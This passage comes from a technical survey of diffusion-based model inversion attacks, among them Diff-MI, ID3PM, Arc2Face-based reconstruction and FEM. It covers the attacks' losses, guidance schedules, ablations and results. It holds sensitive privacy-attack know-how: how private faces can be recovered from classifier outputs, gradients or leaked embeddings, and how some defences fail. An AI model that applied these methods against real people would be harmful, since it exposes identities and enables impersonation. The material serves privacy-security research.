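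Experiments nevertheless support weaker guidance early in sampling. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) learns a schedule for w from data. The learned schedules are weak at high noise, stronger in parts of the middle range, and selectively active at low noise. The researchers also applied guidance in one noise range at a time. High-noise guidance changed the overall layout the most, middle-noise guidance moved the image toward the condition while keeping more of its structure, and low-noise guidance mainly altered local details. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares constant guidance with several alternatives, including one that peaks midway through sampling and one that applies guidance only within an interval.

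No published model inversion attack appears to vary w in this way. Layout and colour carry little information about a person's identity, so guiding mainly at middle noise levels might keep the gain in accuracy while worsening FID and LPIPS less. It might also reduce the need for brightness correction, if strong early guidance causes the colour shift. But researchers developed these schedules with true labels, and pseudo-labels may carry different information at each noise level. The target model may have grouped strangers partly by hair colour or lighting, and guidance at the middle steps would then amplify those features too.

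*MGE* (2026) tunes guidance strength in a related privacy attack, which extracts a diffusion model's own training images, so the diffusion model is the victim and not the attacker's tool. The attack gets stronger and then weaker as its guidance scale grows. The paper attributes this to stronger guidance steering generation closer to the training set but sometimes degrading the images. That scale multiplies a signal about whether an image belonged to the training set, so its best value does not indicate the best w for a classifier's labels.

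### Labels combined with a second network

*Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies a label-conditioned diffusion model to dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one. A model trained on the synthetic images performs about as well as one trained on the originals. The synthetic images look like noise, and some researchers have regarded publishing them as safe for privacy.

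The attacker downloads the synthetic set and infers which network architecture and distillation method its owner used. To do this, the attacker makes many synthetic sets with known methods, records how the training loss falls on each, and trains a classifier to recognise the patterns. The attacker can then train a local model that behaves much like the owner's. The attacker has white-box access to this local model, despite never having had access to the original.

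In the inversion stage, a diffusion model learns from images that the attacker has collected. Its noise predictor is conditioned on the label, which is randomly dropped during training, as in classifier-free guidance. Chen and colleagues also want to use the local model in training, but it cannot classify a noise estimate, so they add a second network. This network takes the clean image implied by the noise estimate and outputs its own prediction of the clean image, plus a per-pixel map of how much weight each network gets in the next sampling step. The local model classifies the predicted image, and the resulting loss updates only the second network, so the noise predictor trains as usual.

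Two extra losses carry information from the local model. The classification loss is low when the local model gives the predicted image the intended label. The trajectory loss is meant to favour images that would train the local model as the synthetic set did. As printed, it divides the size of the training update the image would cause by the size of the update recorded at that stage. It therefore falls whenever an image would cause only a small update, so it overlaps with the classification loss.

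The main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten everyday categories. Attack accuracy ranged from 77% to 95% across five distillation methods, four architectures, and 100 to 1,000 synthetic images per class. Synthetic sets that trained better models generally leaked more. The separate effects of the two losses, measured on one synthetic set, were:

| Extra losses | Attack accuracy | KNN distance |
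|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1,048 |
| Trajectory only | 68% | 832 |
| Classification only | 91% | 593 |
| Both | 94% | 489 |

The label condition alone reached 47%, and most of the improvement came from the local model's gradients. These results do not measure the effect of guidance. Training drops the label at random, but the sampling procedure, as printed, runs the noise predictor only with the label and has no guidance weight w, which is equivalent to w = 0.

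High accuracy is also easier to reach on CIFAR-10 than on faces. The attacker's images included the 20% of the original CIFAR-10 training set that the owner had held out of the distillation, and an additional dataset with the same ten categories. The diffusion model had therefore been trained on ships and dogs, and any convincing ship would count as a success even if it resembled no private photograph. In FaceScrub, each label is one person whose face is not in the public set. Accuracy was much lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, at 52% to 61% for two of the distillation methods.

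## Refining the diffusion model with the target's gradients

Unstoppable Attack gets its information about private people only from the labels that the target model gives to images of other people. An attacker with white-box access can also use the target model's gradients. Diff-MI, by Li and colleagues, uses them to adjust a diffusion model trained on pseudo-labels, to optimise each reconstruction, and to touch up the finished image. They describe Diff-MI as the first white-box model inversion attack built on a diffusion model, although Zheng's attempt on two people came a year earlier.

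### Pretraining and fine-tuning

As in PLG-MI, the attacker keeps the n public images that the target model scores highest for each private label. The noise predictor then trains on these images, with the pseudo-label y as an input:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, y, t)‖²

The value of n depends on the data. Li and colleagues used 200 images per label for birds and 1,000 for chest X-rays. At this point, a ranking is the only information the diffusion model has received from the target model.

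Fine-tuning adds the gradients. The attacker draws starting noise x_T and a private label y, runs a ten-step sampler D to produce an image, passes the image to the target model T, and changes the diffusion model's weights to reduce

E [L_cls(T(D(x_T, y)), y)]

where L_cls is a classification loss that falls as the target model becomes surer of y. This stage uses no photographs, public or private. The diffusion model generates its own training images, and the target model grades them.

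An appendix describes two ways to backpropagate the gradient. In the simpler one, the sampler runs all ten steps but only the last step updates the weights, which wastes most of the computation. Li and colleagues propose using the target model to score the clean-image estimate x̂₀ at every step, so that each step contributes an update. This takes as much memory as the simpler method but trains the diffusion model at several noise levels at once. The estimates from the early steps are blurred averages, as they are in classifier guidance, so the target model still scores some images unlike any photograph it was trained on.

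Adjusting every layer in this way ruins the diffusion model because the fine-tuning loss falls whenever a change to the weights leads to a higher score from the target model, even if the change makes the noise estimates less accurate. With all the weights free to change, nothing preserves the network's ability to predict noise.

Li and colleagues restricted the changes to the label embedding, which holds one learned vector per private label, and to the middle block of the network. The noise predictor is a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again, and the middle block works at the smallest size. Changes there probably affect the overall content of the face more than the fine texture that the outer layers handle. Tuning the whole middle block raised accuracy but cost some fidelity, so the researchers measured how far each of its 13 layers had moved:

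Δ = ‖θ′ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖

where θ and θ′ are a layer's weights before and after fine-tuning. Five layers had moved much more than the rest, and the final attack tunes only those five and the label embedding. Tuning the top three gave even better accuracy and FID but took much longer to converge.

The researchers also stopped fine-tuning early because, as the loss approached its minimum, the images began to include features that raised the target model's score but meant nothing to a viewer. With public images from CelebA, they stopped after 10 to 20 epochs, depending on the target model. For other public datasets, they stopped once the target model gave 99% of the generated images the intended label.

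### Optimising the image instead of sampling it

The attacker could now sample faces from the tuned model in the usual way. Diff-MI instead treats the image x₀ as the unknown and improves it directly, using a method from Graikos, Jojic and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion models as plug-and-play priors*. They showed that a trained diffusion model can serve as a fixed prior p(x) next to any differentiable constraint. In Diff-MI the constraint is the target model, and the quantity to minimise is

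L_prior(x₀) + L_cls(T(x₀), y)

with

L_prior(x₀) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, y, t)‖²

This is the diffusion model's training loss, but the attacker uses it to update the image instead of the network's weights. The attacker adds known noise to the current image and measures how accurately the network estimates that noise. The network is more accurate on images like those it trained on, so a low error indicates a plausible image.

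The one-dimensional Gaussian case shows why the error can stand in for a probability. Suppose x₀ is a single number that follows N(0, 1). The best possible noise estimate is then √(1 − ᾱₜ) · xₜ, and averaging the squared error over ε gives

ᾱₜ² + ᾱₜ(1 − ᾱₜ) · x₀²

The part that depends on x₀ has the same shape as −log p(x₀), which is x₀²/2 plus a constant. For real images, the total error is only an upper bound on −log p(x₀), up to a constant and with suitable weights on the noise levels. Minimising L_prior + L_cls is therefore close to searching for the most probable image under Bayes' rule. However, the prior in Diff-MI already depends on the label y, so the target model's outputs count twice, once through the pseudo-labels and fine-tuning and again through L_cls.

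The Gaussian case also shows that an optimiser's results vary less than a sampler's. The error is lowest at x₀ = 0, the most probable value, so an optimiser moves towards that peak, whereas a sampler would return values spread around it. Li and colleagues measured this effect in images with precision and recall, where low recall means little variety. Against VGG16 with CelebA as the public data, Diff-MI had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.09, compared with 0.72 and 0.21 for PLG-MI and 0.60 and 0.86 for GMI. Li and colleagues accept the loss of variety because, they argue, one accurate picture is enough to expose a person.

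The search starts from pure noise and takes 30 steps. The noise level t falls from 1,000 to 200, with a random shift of up to 50, so that the prior shapes the layout first and the details later. The resulting image still contains visible noise, which the researchers attribute to the classification loss. To clean the image, the attacker adds noise up to level 150 and then denoises it with the diffusion model alone, which keeps the overall structure.

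The last stage is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard algorithm for making adversarial examples. It takes ten small steps that raise the target model's score for y and keeps the total change under a fixed limit.

#### The classification loss

PLG-MI's max-margin loss raises the target label's logit relative to its single strongest rival. Diff-MI compares that logit with those of the k strongest rivals, so the face has to differ from all the people the target model scores as most similar. FID was lowest at k = 20. Raising k to 30 or 40 increased attack accuracy but worsened FID, which Li and colleagues interpret as the start of overfitting to the target model.

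A further term pulls the image's features, taken from the target model's second-to-last layer, toward a reference point. The idea comes from *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which drew the reference from the features of the whole public dataset. Diff-MI uses a separate reference for each label, the average features of the images pseudo-labelled with it. This improved FID but slightly lowered accuracy, as one would expect, since the reference is computed from lookalikes rather than images of the person.

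#### How this differs from guided sampling

In guided sampling, the noisy image goes through the noise levels once, and the target model receives only the estimate x̂₀. In Diff-MI, the target model receives the image x₀ itself at every step. Its gradient reaches the pixels without a backward pass through the noise predictor, and later steps can correct earlier mistakes. The method is weakest at the start, when x₀ is pure noise and the target model's gradient contains little information about faces.

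Li and colleagues compared their optimisation with ordinary 50-step DDIM sampling from the same tuned model, on two public datasets and three target models. Optimisation gave both higher accuracy and lower FID in most cases. The setup favours optimisation because the DDIM sampler received no gradients from the target model during sampling. Nobody appears to have compared the optimisation with a sampler that applies classifier guidance at each step.

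### Classifier-free guidance in Diff-MI

Diff-MI appears to use classifier-free guidance when it optimises images, since an appendix gives a guidance scale of 3.0 for that step. The extrapolation would take place inside the prior loss, not in a sampler. But the pretraining loss always includes the label, so the attack should have no unconditional estimate to extrapolate from. The appendix does not define the scale, so 3.0 could mean w = 3 or w = 2.

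The effect is easiest to see in the error that the prior loss measures. With the guided estimate in place of the conditional one, the error becomes

[ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − ε] + w · [ε_θ(xₜ, t, y) − ε_θ(xₜ, t)]

The bracket without w is the ordinary prediction error, and the bracket multiplied by w is the guidance term. An optimiser that follows this error pushes the image toward whatever distinguishes the label's lookalikes from the public data, in addition to the push from the target model.

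No ablation varies the guidance scale, so it is unclear how much of Diff-MI's accuracy or low recall comes from guidance. Measurements for Unstoppable Attack suggest that guidance could affect both, but that attack lacks the classification loss that could make guidance redundant in Diff-MI.

### Results on faces

The main tests use 64 × 64 images and a target model trained on 30,027 CelebA photographs of 1,000 people. The public data are 30,000 CelebA images of other people. A harder test instead uses public images from FaceScrub or FFHQ, a collection of portraits from Flickr. Li and colleagues reran the GAN-based attacks and made five reconstructions for each of the first 300 labels. The table compares Diff-MI with PLG-MI, the most accurate of those attacks.

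| Public data | Target model | PLG-MI accuracy | Diff-MI accuracy | PLG-MI FID | Diff-MI FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | VGG16 | 97.47% | 93.47% | 33.27 | 23.82 |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 99.67% | 97.40% | 33.16 | 25.77 |
| CelebA | Face.evoLVe | 99.67% | 94.93% | 31.48 | 28.16 |
| FFHQ | VGG16 | 87.07% | 78.07% | 43.55 | 28.82 |
| FFHQ | ResNet-152 | 96.67% | 94.73% | 44.15 | 37.82 |
| FFHQ | Face.evoLVe | 93.13% | 92.60% | 48.45 | 37.73 |
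| FaceScrub | VGG16 | 83.00% | 75.13% | 34.08 | 25.74 |
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 96.73% | 90.40% | 40.34 | 29.53 |
| FaceScrub | Face.evoLVe | 91.87% | 89.53% | 40.00 | 27.44 |

Diff-MI had the lower FID and the lower accuracy in all nine settings. Its FID was 20% lower on average with CelebA as public data, the figure given in the paper's abstract, and about 25% lower with the other two datasets. The accuracy gap ranged from half a point to nine points and was widest against VGG16, the target model that leaked least under every attack. Diff-MI also had the lower KNN distance in every setting, by 19 to 88 points on values above 1,000. GMI and KED-MI were far less accurate, at 8% to 36% and 34% to 75% respectively.

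The fidelity gain is much smaller on measures that compare individual images. With CelebA as public data, Diff-MI's LPIPS distance from the private photographs was 1% to 3% lower than PLG-MI's. Diff-MI also did better on pixel-level measures. With VGG16 as the target, for example, its PSNR, which rises as pixel errors shrink, was 15.6, against 14.8 for PLG-MI. With FaceScrub as public data and VGG16 as the target, PLG-MI was slightly ahead on PSNR and on the version of LPIPS that uses VGG features. As a set, Diff-MI's reconstructions therefore look considerably more like real photographs than PLG-MI's do, but they look only a little more like the particular people.

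The rerun baselines differ from the published ones in both directions. For PLG-MI against VGG16, Yuan and colleagues report 89% accuracy with FFHQ as public data, close to the rerun's 87%, and 55% with FaceScrub, where the rerun reached 83%. Li and colleagues therefore did not weaken their main competitor on accuracy. However, PLG-MI's published FID against Face.evoLVe is 26.75, lower than both the rerun's 31.48 and Diff-MI's 28.16. Different protocols for computing FID could explain this, so the 20% advantage is a result within one laboratory's protocol.

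#### Higher resolution

PPA targets larger images, so Li and colleagues also tested Diff-MI at 224 × 224 pixels. They trained a ResNet-152 on the 1,000 people with the most photographs in CelebA, gave the attacker FFHQ as public data, and used a latent diffusion model to reduce computation. Diff-MI reached 91.38% accuracy and an FID of 57.51, compared with 77.26% and 64.11 for PPA.

Li and colleagues posted their paper in July 2024 and revised it that November, and these numbers come from the revision. The original version reported 76.30% for Diff-MI and 48.74% for PPA in what it describes as the same setup. Both figures are higher in the revision, and Diff-MI still leads, but by 14 points instead of 28. PPA ran with its default settings, so a change this large in its result shows how much these comparisons depend on implementation details.

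### Results on birds and chest X-rays

Two other tests use birds and chest X-rays instead of faces. In the bird test, the target model recognises 50 species from the CUB-200-2011 dataset, and the public data show the other 150. In the X-ray test, the target model sorts images into 14 disease categories, and the public data are either X-rays without findings from the same collection or images from another collection, CheXpert. Each cell gives attack accuracy followed by FID.

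| Test | KED-MI | PLG-MI | Diff-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 46.20%, 199.5 | 70.60%, 116.9 | 79.20%, 58.1 |
| X-rays, same collection | 52.86%, 100.7 | 37.43%, 150.4 | 63.50%, 69.2 |
| X-rays, CheXpert | 50.50%, 153.8 | 34.00%, 119.8 | 70.36%, 74.4 |

Here Diff-MI won on accuracy as well as FID, and by larger margins than on faces. Li and colleagues explain that the GAN-based attacks are sensitive to their hyperparameters and need retuning for each new dataset, while Diff-MI needs little. This is a practical advantage because an attacker cannot tune against private images, but it also means that the gap partly reflects how well the researchers tuned the GANs. They did change two of Diff-MI's own settings, n and k, for each dataset.

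A success also means something different in these tests because each class of X-rays contains images from many patients. A reconstruction that the evaluation classifier accepts shows what a disease looks like but does not identify a patient. The paper also appears to misdescribe the evaluation classifier for these tests, because it states that the classifier was trained on the public images, which do not include the private classes.

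### Testing the claim of lower FID

The 20% figure comes from comparing Diff-MI with PLG-MI, the most accurate earlier attack but not the one with the lowest FID. Two GAN-based attacks that keep their images closer to the prior had lower FIDs: Variational Model Inversion (VMI), which penalises latent vectors for leaving the Gaussian, and PPA. Li and colleagues report both comparisons at 64 × 64 pixels. Each cell again gives accuracy and FID.

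| Target model | VMI, CelebA as public data | Diff-MI, CelebA | PPA, FFHQ as public data | Diff-MI, FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 54.60%, 20.61 | 93.47%, 23.82 | 19.53%, 24.79 | 78.07%, 28.82 |
| ResNet-152 | 74.33%, 21.50 | 97.40%, 25.77 | 22.93%, 24.82 | 94.73%, 37.82 |
| Face.evoLVe | 68.27%, 19.45 | 94.93%, 28.16 | 21.87%, 27.17 | 92.60%, 37.73 |

VMI's FID was 13% to 31% lower than Diff-MI's, and PPA's was 14% to 34% lower. But Diff-MI's accuracy was 23 to 39 points higher than VMI's and 59 to 72 points higher than PPA's. PPA's accuracy at this size is a poor measure of the method, which was designed for large images. At 224 pixels, PPA's accuracy came within 14 points of Diff-MI's, and its FID was worse.

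So the claim of better fidelity holds when compared with attacks of similar accuracy, but not with all attacks. One would expect this trade-off between accuracy and fidelity. Against VGG16, GMI had a better FID than PLG-MI (28.04 versus 33.27) but an accuracy of only 23%. The trade-off also appears when researchers improve a GAN-based attack without changing its prior. In *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, a new loss and an augmented set of models raised VMI's top-5 accuracy against a ResNet-34 from 82% to 91%, while its FID worsened from 16.8 to 23.6.

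Comparing the accuracy of attacks with similar FIDs is a fairer test of the diffusion prior. Against VGG16, Diff-MI without its fine-tuning stage reached 75.87% accuracy with an FID of 20.95, while VMI reached 54.60% with an FID of 20.61. The two attacks differ in more than their priors, since VMI's generator is not trained with pseudo-labels, but this 21-point gap supports the diffusion model better than the 20% average does.

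### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues removed or replaced one part of Diff-MI at a time, with VGG16 as the target and CelebA as public data.

| Version | Accuracy | FID | KNN distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 93.47% | 23.82 | 1,082 |
| Without the final PGD step | 90.47% | 24.33 | 1,107 |
| Cross-entropy as the classification loss | 88.73% | 24.98 | 1,100 |
| Max-margin as the classification loss | 91.20% | 25.06 | 1,102 |
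| Without fine-tuning | 75.87% | 20.95 | 1,117 |

Fine-tuning had the largest effect: it added nearly 18 points of accuracy but worsened FID by about 3 points. The new classification loss added 2 points of accuracy over PLG-MI's loss, and PGD added 3.

The gain from PGD is hard to interpret because the evaluation classifier was trained on the same photographs as the target model, and an image altered to fool one network can sometimes fool another, especially when they share training data. PGD also slightly lowered FID and KNN distance, which an adversarial pattern would not obviously do. But KNN distance is computed from the evaluation classifier's features, so it is not an independent check on that classifier.

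#### What people preferred

Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk compared pairs of reconstructions, one from the complete Diff-MI attack and one from another method. For one question, they chose the image that looked more realistic. For the other, they saw three private photographs of the target person and chose the more similar reconstruction. The table shows how often they chose the complete attack's image.

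| Compared with | More realistic | More similar to the person |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 68.97% | 68.92% |
| KED-MI | 88.80% | 78.37% |
| PLG-MI | 85.92% | 73.44% |
| Diff-MI without fine-tuning | 33.22% | 47.18% |

People preferred Diff-MI to PLG-MI on both questions, although the evaluation classifier had ranked PLG-MI higher on accuracy. They also judged the version without fine-tuning more realistic, by two to one, and were nearly evenly split on similarity. Fine-tuning added 18 points of accuracy but did not make the faces look more like the target people to human judges.

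Li and colleagues reply that workers tend to pick the more realistic face even when asked about similarity. This is plausible, but it applies equally to Diff-MI's win over PLG-MI, where the realism gap was wide. GMI did better against Diff-MI than PLG-MI did on both questions, even though the evaluation classifier recognised the right person in only 23% of GMI's faces, compared with 97% of PLG-MI's. Human similarity judgments and attack accuracy therefore seem to measure different things, and fine-tuning improved only attack accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers choose whether to fine-tune according to which of the two they care about.

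### A defended target model

Li and colleagues also attacked a VGG16 trained with BiDO, a defence that makes a model's internal features depend less on the input image and more on the label. Diff-MI's accuracy fell from 93.47% to 81.00%, and FID rose from 23.82 to 27.58. LPIPS barely changed, from 0.300 to 0.304.

The researchers call the attack robust because its images were still better than those of the GAN-based attacks. The GAN-based attacks were run against the undefended model, so the comparison is a demanding test of image quality, but it does not show whether they would have lost more or less accuracy than Diff-MI under BiDO. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) reports that PPA reached only 35.11% accuracy against a BiDO-trained ResNet-152. That model was trained on FaceScrub at high resolution, so the result cannot settle whether a diffusion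 prior helps against the defence.

### Training cost and stated limits

Pretraining Diff-MI took 48 hours on two A40 graphics cards, and fine-tuning took one more hour. Training PLG-MI's GAN took 24 hours on one card. Diff-MI reconstructed a batch of 64 images in 50 seconds, compared with 120 for PLG-MI, because it needs 30 optimisation steps instead of 300.

Diff-MI's faster reconstruction rarely makes up for its longer training. It needs about 73 more card-hours before the first image and saves 70 seconds per batch, so it reduces total compute time only after about 240,000 reconstructions. The main tests used 1,500 per target model. An attacker also has to repeat the training for every new target model, which PPA and DiffUMI don't require.

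Li and colleagues name two limitations, the resources needed to train a diffusion model from scratch and the remaining trade-off between accuracy and fidelity. They planned to study pretrained diffusion models next, which would reduce the resources needed.

### Use in later research

No independent group appears to have reproduced Diff-MI's results, and no published test appears to contradict them. Papers from 2025 and 2026 have mostly kept GANs as the image prior. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* tests its improvements on GMI, KED-MI, PLG-MI and PPA. Smith and colleagues use PPA and IF-GMI, both with the same StyleGAN2 pretrained on FFHQ. IF-GMI, by Qiu and colleagues, also optimises features inside the generator. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses PPA, IF-GMI and the attack by Peng and colleagues that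 retrains the generator on its own best reconstructions.

Training time may be part of the reason, since studies of defences attack many target models and Diff-MI would need two days of training for each. *DiffMI* (2025), the renamed DiffUMI paper, also leaves out attacks like Diff-MI because they need training on a fixed set of people and cannot reconstruct anyone outside it, whereas DiffUMI targets faces that the recognition model has never seen.

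Diff-MI also depends on a gradient that some deployed models do not provide. Many devices run quantised models, which store and compute with 8-bit integers to save memory. Rounding to integers has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) found that PLG-MI got no usable gradient from quantised palmprint classifiers. Diff-MI's fine-tuning, image optimisation and PGD step would presumably fail for the same reason. Its pretraining would still work, because ranking public images needs only the model's outputs. Unstoppable Attack would still work too. The attacker could also train a surrogate, a second network that imitates the target's labels, and use its gradients.

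## Generating faces from embeddings

Unstoppable Attack and Diff-MI need a new diffusion model for every target classifier, because a label has no meaning outside the classifier that assigns it. Embeddings do not have this problem. A face recognition model F computes an embedding e = F(x) for any photograph x, so an attacker who can query F can turn a collection of public faces into exact pairs of image and condition, and train a noise predictor on them:

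L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, F(x₀))‖²

Blanking the embedding in some training examples teaches the network to make the unconditional estimate that classifier-free guidance needs. Because the network takes an embedding as input, one generator works for anyone whom F can represent, including private people who were not in its training data. DiffUMI, the attack in *DiffMI*, also starts from an embedding but has to run a new search for every face.

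The attacker must already hold the person's embedding, for example from a stolen database of enrolled users. As with DiffUMI, a successful attack reconstructs that person's face, whereas GMI, PLG-MI and Diff-MI aim to recover a classifier's training data.

### ID3PM

*Controllable Inversion of Black-Box Face Recognition Models via Diffusion* (Kansy et al., 2023) introduced this design under the name ID3PM. It begins with a network g trained to minimise ‖x − g(e)‖² over pairs of image and embedding. Many different photographs have nearly the same embedding, so the best such network returns their blurry average. If the network also receives a noisy copy of x, the same objective becomes the noise-prediction loss above. The attacker can then sample faces with a given embedding without computing a gradient of F.

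The researchers trained the model on 69,000 portraits from FFHQ, and training took about two days on one consumer graphics card. A learned layer projects the embedding and adds it to the encoding of the noise step. The model generates faces at 64 × 64 pixels, and a second diffusion model enlarges them to 256 × 256.

In theory this model would not need guidance, because F is deterministic and every face in p(x | e) already has the embedding e. In practice the network uses the embedding imperfectly, and guidance partly compensates. Kansy and colleagues use the scale s = 1 + w, which the table below converts to w. The identity distances compare reconstructions with the original person. LPIPS here compares reconstructions of the same person with each other, so a higher value means more variety.

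| w | ArcFace distance | FaceNet distance | LPIPS between samples | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.291 | 0.234 | 0.315 | 6.79 | 0.517 |
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.211 | 0.301 | 7.44 | 0.516 |
| 1 | 0.247 | 0.203 | 0.290 | 8.50 | 0.508 |
| 1.5 | 0.242 | 0.201 | 0.282 | 9.29 | 0.506 |
| 2 | 0.239 | 0.200 | 0.274 | 10.12 | 0.488 |

Raising w from 0 to 2 reduced the ArcFace distance by 18% and the FaceNet distance by 15%, but worsened FID by 49%. Most of the improvement in distance came by w = 1, the default. Unstoppable Attack kept gaining accuracy up to about w = 4. This fits the difference in conditioning, since guidance with pseudo-labels also has to close the gap between the lookalikes and the person, a gap that exact embeddings don't leave. The FID values are probably too favourable because they use the first 10,000 FFHQ images, on which the generator had trained, but this should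 not affect the trend.

Contrast and saturation also rose with the guidance scale w in ID3PM, which uses no pseudo-labels. Guidance may therefore partly explain why Unstoppable Attack needed a brightness correction.

#### Comparison with other inverters

Kansy and colleagues tested likeness on standard benchmarks in which a recognition model decides whether two photographs show the same person. They replaced one photograph in each same-person pair with its reconstruction. Half of the pairs show different people and stay unchanged, so a method that never recovered the person would still score about 50%. The table gives the results on LFW and adds DarkerBB, an attack from *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* that uses no neural generator. DarkerBB describes a face as an average face plus a weighted sum of 1,024 eigenfaces, the main directions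 in which the FFHQ portraits vary, and adjusts the weights using only similarity scores.

| Replacement photograph | Image prior | Judged by ArcFace | Judged by FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | None | 99.83% | 99.65% |
| NbNet | None | 87.32% | 92.48% |
| StyleGAN search | GAN | 82.43% | 95.45% |
| Vec2Face | GAN | 99.13% | 98.05% |
| ID3PM, FaceNet embeddings | Diffusion | 97.65% | 98.98% |
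| ID3PM, InsightFace embeddings | Diffusion | 99.20% | 96.02% |
| DarkerBB, FaceNet scores | Eigenfaces | 95.80% | 99.07% |
| DarkerBB, ArcFace scores | Eigenfaces | 99.78% | 92.23% |

ID3PM was far more reliable than StyleGAN search, which tries about 400 latent vectors per face and sometimes produces a different person's face. On LFW, ID3PM performed about as well as Vec2Face. But on a benchmark that pairs frontal and profile photographs, ArcFace accuracy was 94% to 96% for ID3PM and 89% for Vec2Face. Vec2Face also needed more data, about 490,000 photographs sorted by person.

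When 25 participants ranked five sets of reconstructions, StyleGAN search had the best average rank for realism, at 1.39 against 2.05 for the better version of the diffusion model ID3PM. ID3PM led on likeness, at 1.90 against 2.53, and the exact conditioning probably explains much of that advantage.

DarkerBB complicates the case for a diffusion prior. Across three benchmarks, it beat ID3PM in five of six comparisons when the faces were evaluated with the same type of recognition model as the one attacked, but lost five of six when they were evaluated with the other type. DarkerBB's search maximises one model's score and so fits that model closely, whereas ID3PM's training does not reward patterns that fool the recogniser. The diffusion model's main advantages are therefore that its faces transfer better to another recogniser and that it needs fewer queries. DarkerBB makes two queries in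 each of about 20,000 steps per face, while ID3PM needs none once the attacker has the embedding.

### Arc2Face as a ready-made generator

A generator conditioned on embeddings has to interpolate between the people in its training data, so that data must include many people. *Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas et al., 2024) compares the same kind of model trained on FFHQ, on a tenth of WebFace42M (about 4 million photographs of 200,000 people), and on all 42 million photographs in WebFace42M. The FFHQ model preserved identity poorly, but training on a tenth of WebFace42M was enough to do much better.

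Arc2Face starts from Stable Diffusion v1.5. Its developers used one fixed prompt, "photo of a person", with an added placeholder word, and replaced that word's vector with the person's ArcFace embedding. They retrained both the text encoder and the noise predictor on about 21 million photographs of a million people, until the model responded only to the embedding. The original photographs were 112 pixels wide, so the developers enlarged them with a face restoration network. Some of the fine skin and hair detail in Arc2Face's output therefore comes from what that network added to the training images.

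Arc2Face uses classifier-free guidance with a scale of 3, which is w = 2 under the usual Stable Diffusion convention. The researchers tested it on 500 synthetic faces it had never seen. The average ArcFace cosine similarity was 0.74 between its outputs and the input faces, but only 0.37 between its outputs and the closest training photographs, which is good evidence that the model does not simply reproduce training faces. The researchers also compressed the embeddings and found that at least 300 to 400 of the 512 dimensions were needed to avoid visible distortion, so the information about a face is spread over most of the vector.

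Arc2Face was built for image synthesis and for making artificial training data, not for attacks. It accepts embeddings from only one ArcFace network. Another network maps the same face to a different vector, even if it uses the same loss function, because its initial random weights and training photographs were different.

### Translating embeddings between recognisers

An attacker can avoid retraining the generator by translating the stolen embedding into one that the generator accepts. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024), in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, did this for Arc2Face with a single linear layer. They ran 60,000 FFHQ portraits through the recogniser that produced the stolen embedding and the one whose embeddings Arc2Face accepts, then fitted the layer to predict the second embedding from the first. This needs only black-box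 access to the first recogniser. If both embeddings have 512 numbers, the layer has about 262,000 weights, compared with the billions in some large image models.

They assume that the attacker can submit the reconstruction directly to a face recognition system, which may differ from the one that leaked the embedding. They found that the attack outperformed earlier ones on six recognisers and that more accurate recognisers were more vulnerable. Part of this link probably comes from how vulnerability was measured, because a recogniser that rejects many genuine photographs of a person will also reject many good reconstructions.

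#### The February 2026 method

*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (Han, Li and Denzler, 2026) describes an attack called FEM, which replaces the linear layer with a small nonlinear network and replaces Arc2Face with IPA-FaceID, another extension of Stable Diffusion that accepts face embeddings. The attacker has a leaked embedding, black-box access to the recogniser that computed it, and public or synthetic faces. The mapping network works better as a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns the shape of its activation functions as well as its weights. The text prompt is always "front portrait of a person", so that only the embedding determines identity.

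The researchers trained the mapping on FFHQ and attacked embeddings of 1,000 people from CelebA-HQ. The table shows the average rate at which four other recognisers accepted the reconstruction as the right person, at a threshold at which they accept 1% of strangers. The last four targets are recognition models modified to protect privacy. Both FaceTI and MAP²V use a StyleGAN, but FaceTI trains a network to find the latent vectors.

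| Target recogniser | No mapping | FaceTI | MAP²V | FEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 7.5% | 72.7% | 77.9% | 83.7% |
| IR152 | 6.2% | 66.0% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| DCTDP | 5.6% | not run | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| PartialFace | 5.5% | not run | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| HFCF | 7.1% | not run | 28.0% | 83.1% |
| MinusFace | 5.3% | not run | 20.2% | 67.6% |

Without the mapping, IPA-FaceID produced faces that rarely matched, which confirms that embeddings from different networks are not interchangeable. The privacy-preserving recognisers offered little protection against FEM because most of them hide the input image but leave the embedding exposed.

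FEM's advantage over the GAN-based attacks depends on the data. On 500 low-resolution photographs from LFW, MAP²V averaged 65.0% and FEM averaged 63.3%. FEM took 2.6 seconds per face, compared with 111 seconds for MAP²V.

Han and colleagues also tested damaged and protected embeddings. With fewer than 30% of an embedding's values available, FEM still had a 32.5% success rate measured with ArcFace, though the images had obvious flaws. Fawkes, a tool that subtly changes photographs to confuse face recognition, cut FEM's average success rate against IRSE50 from 84% to 48%.

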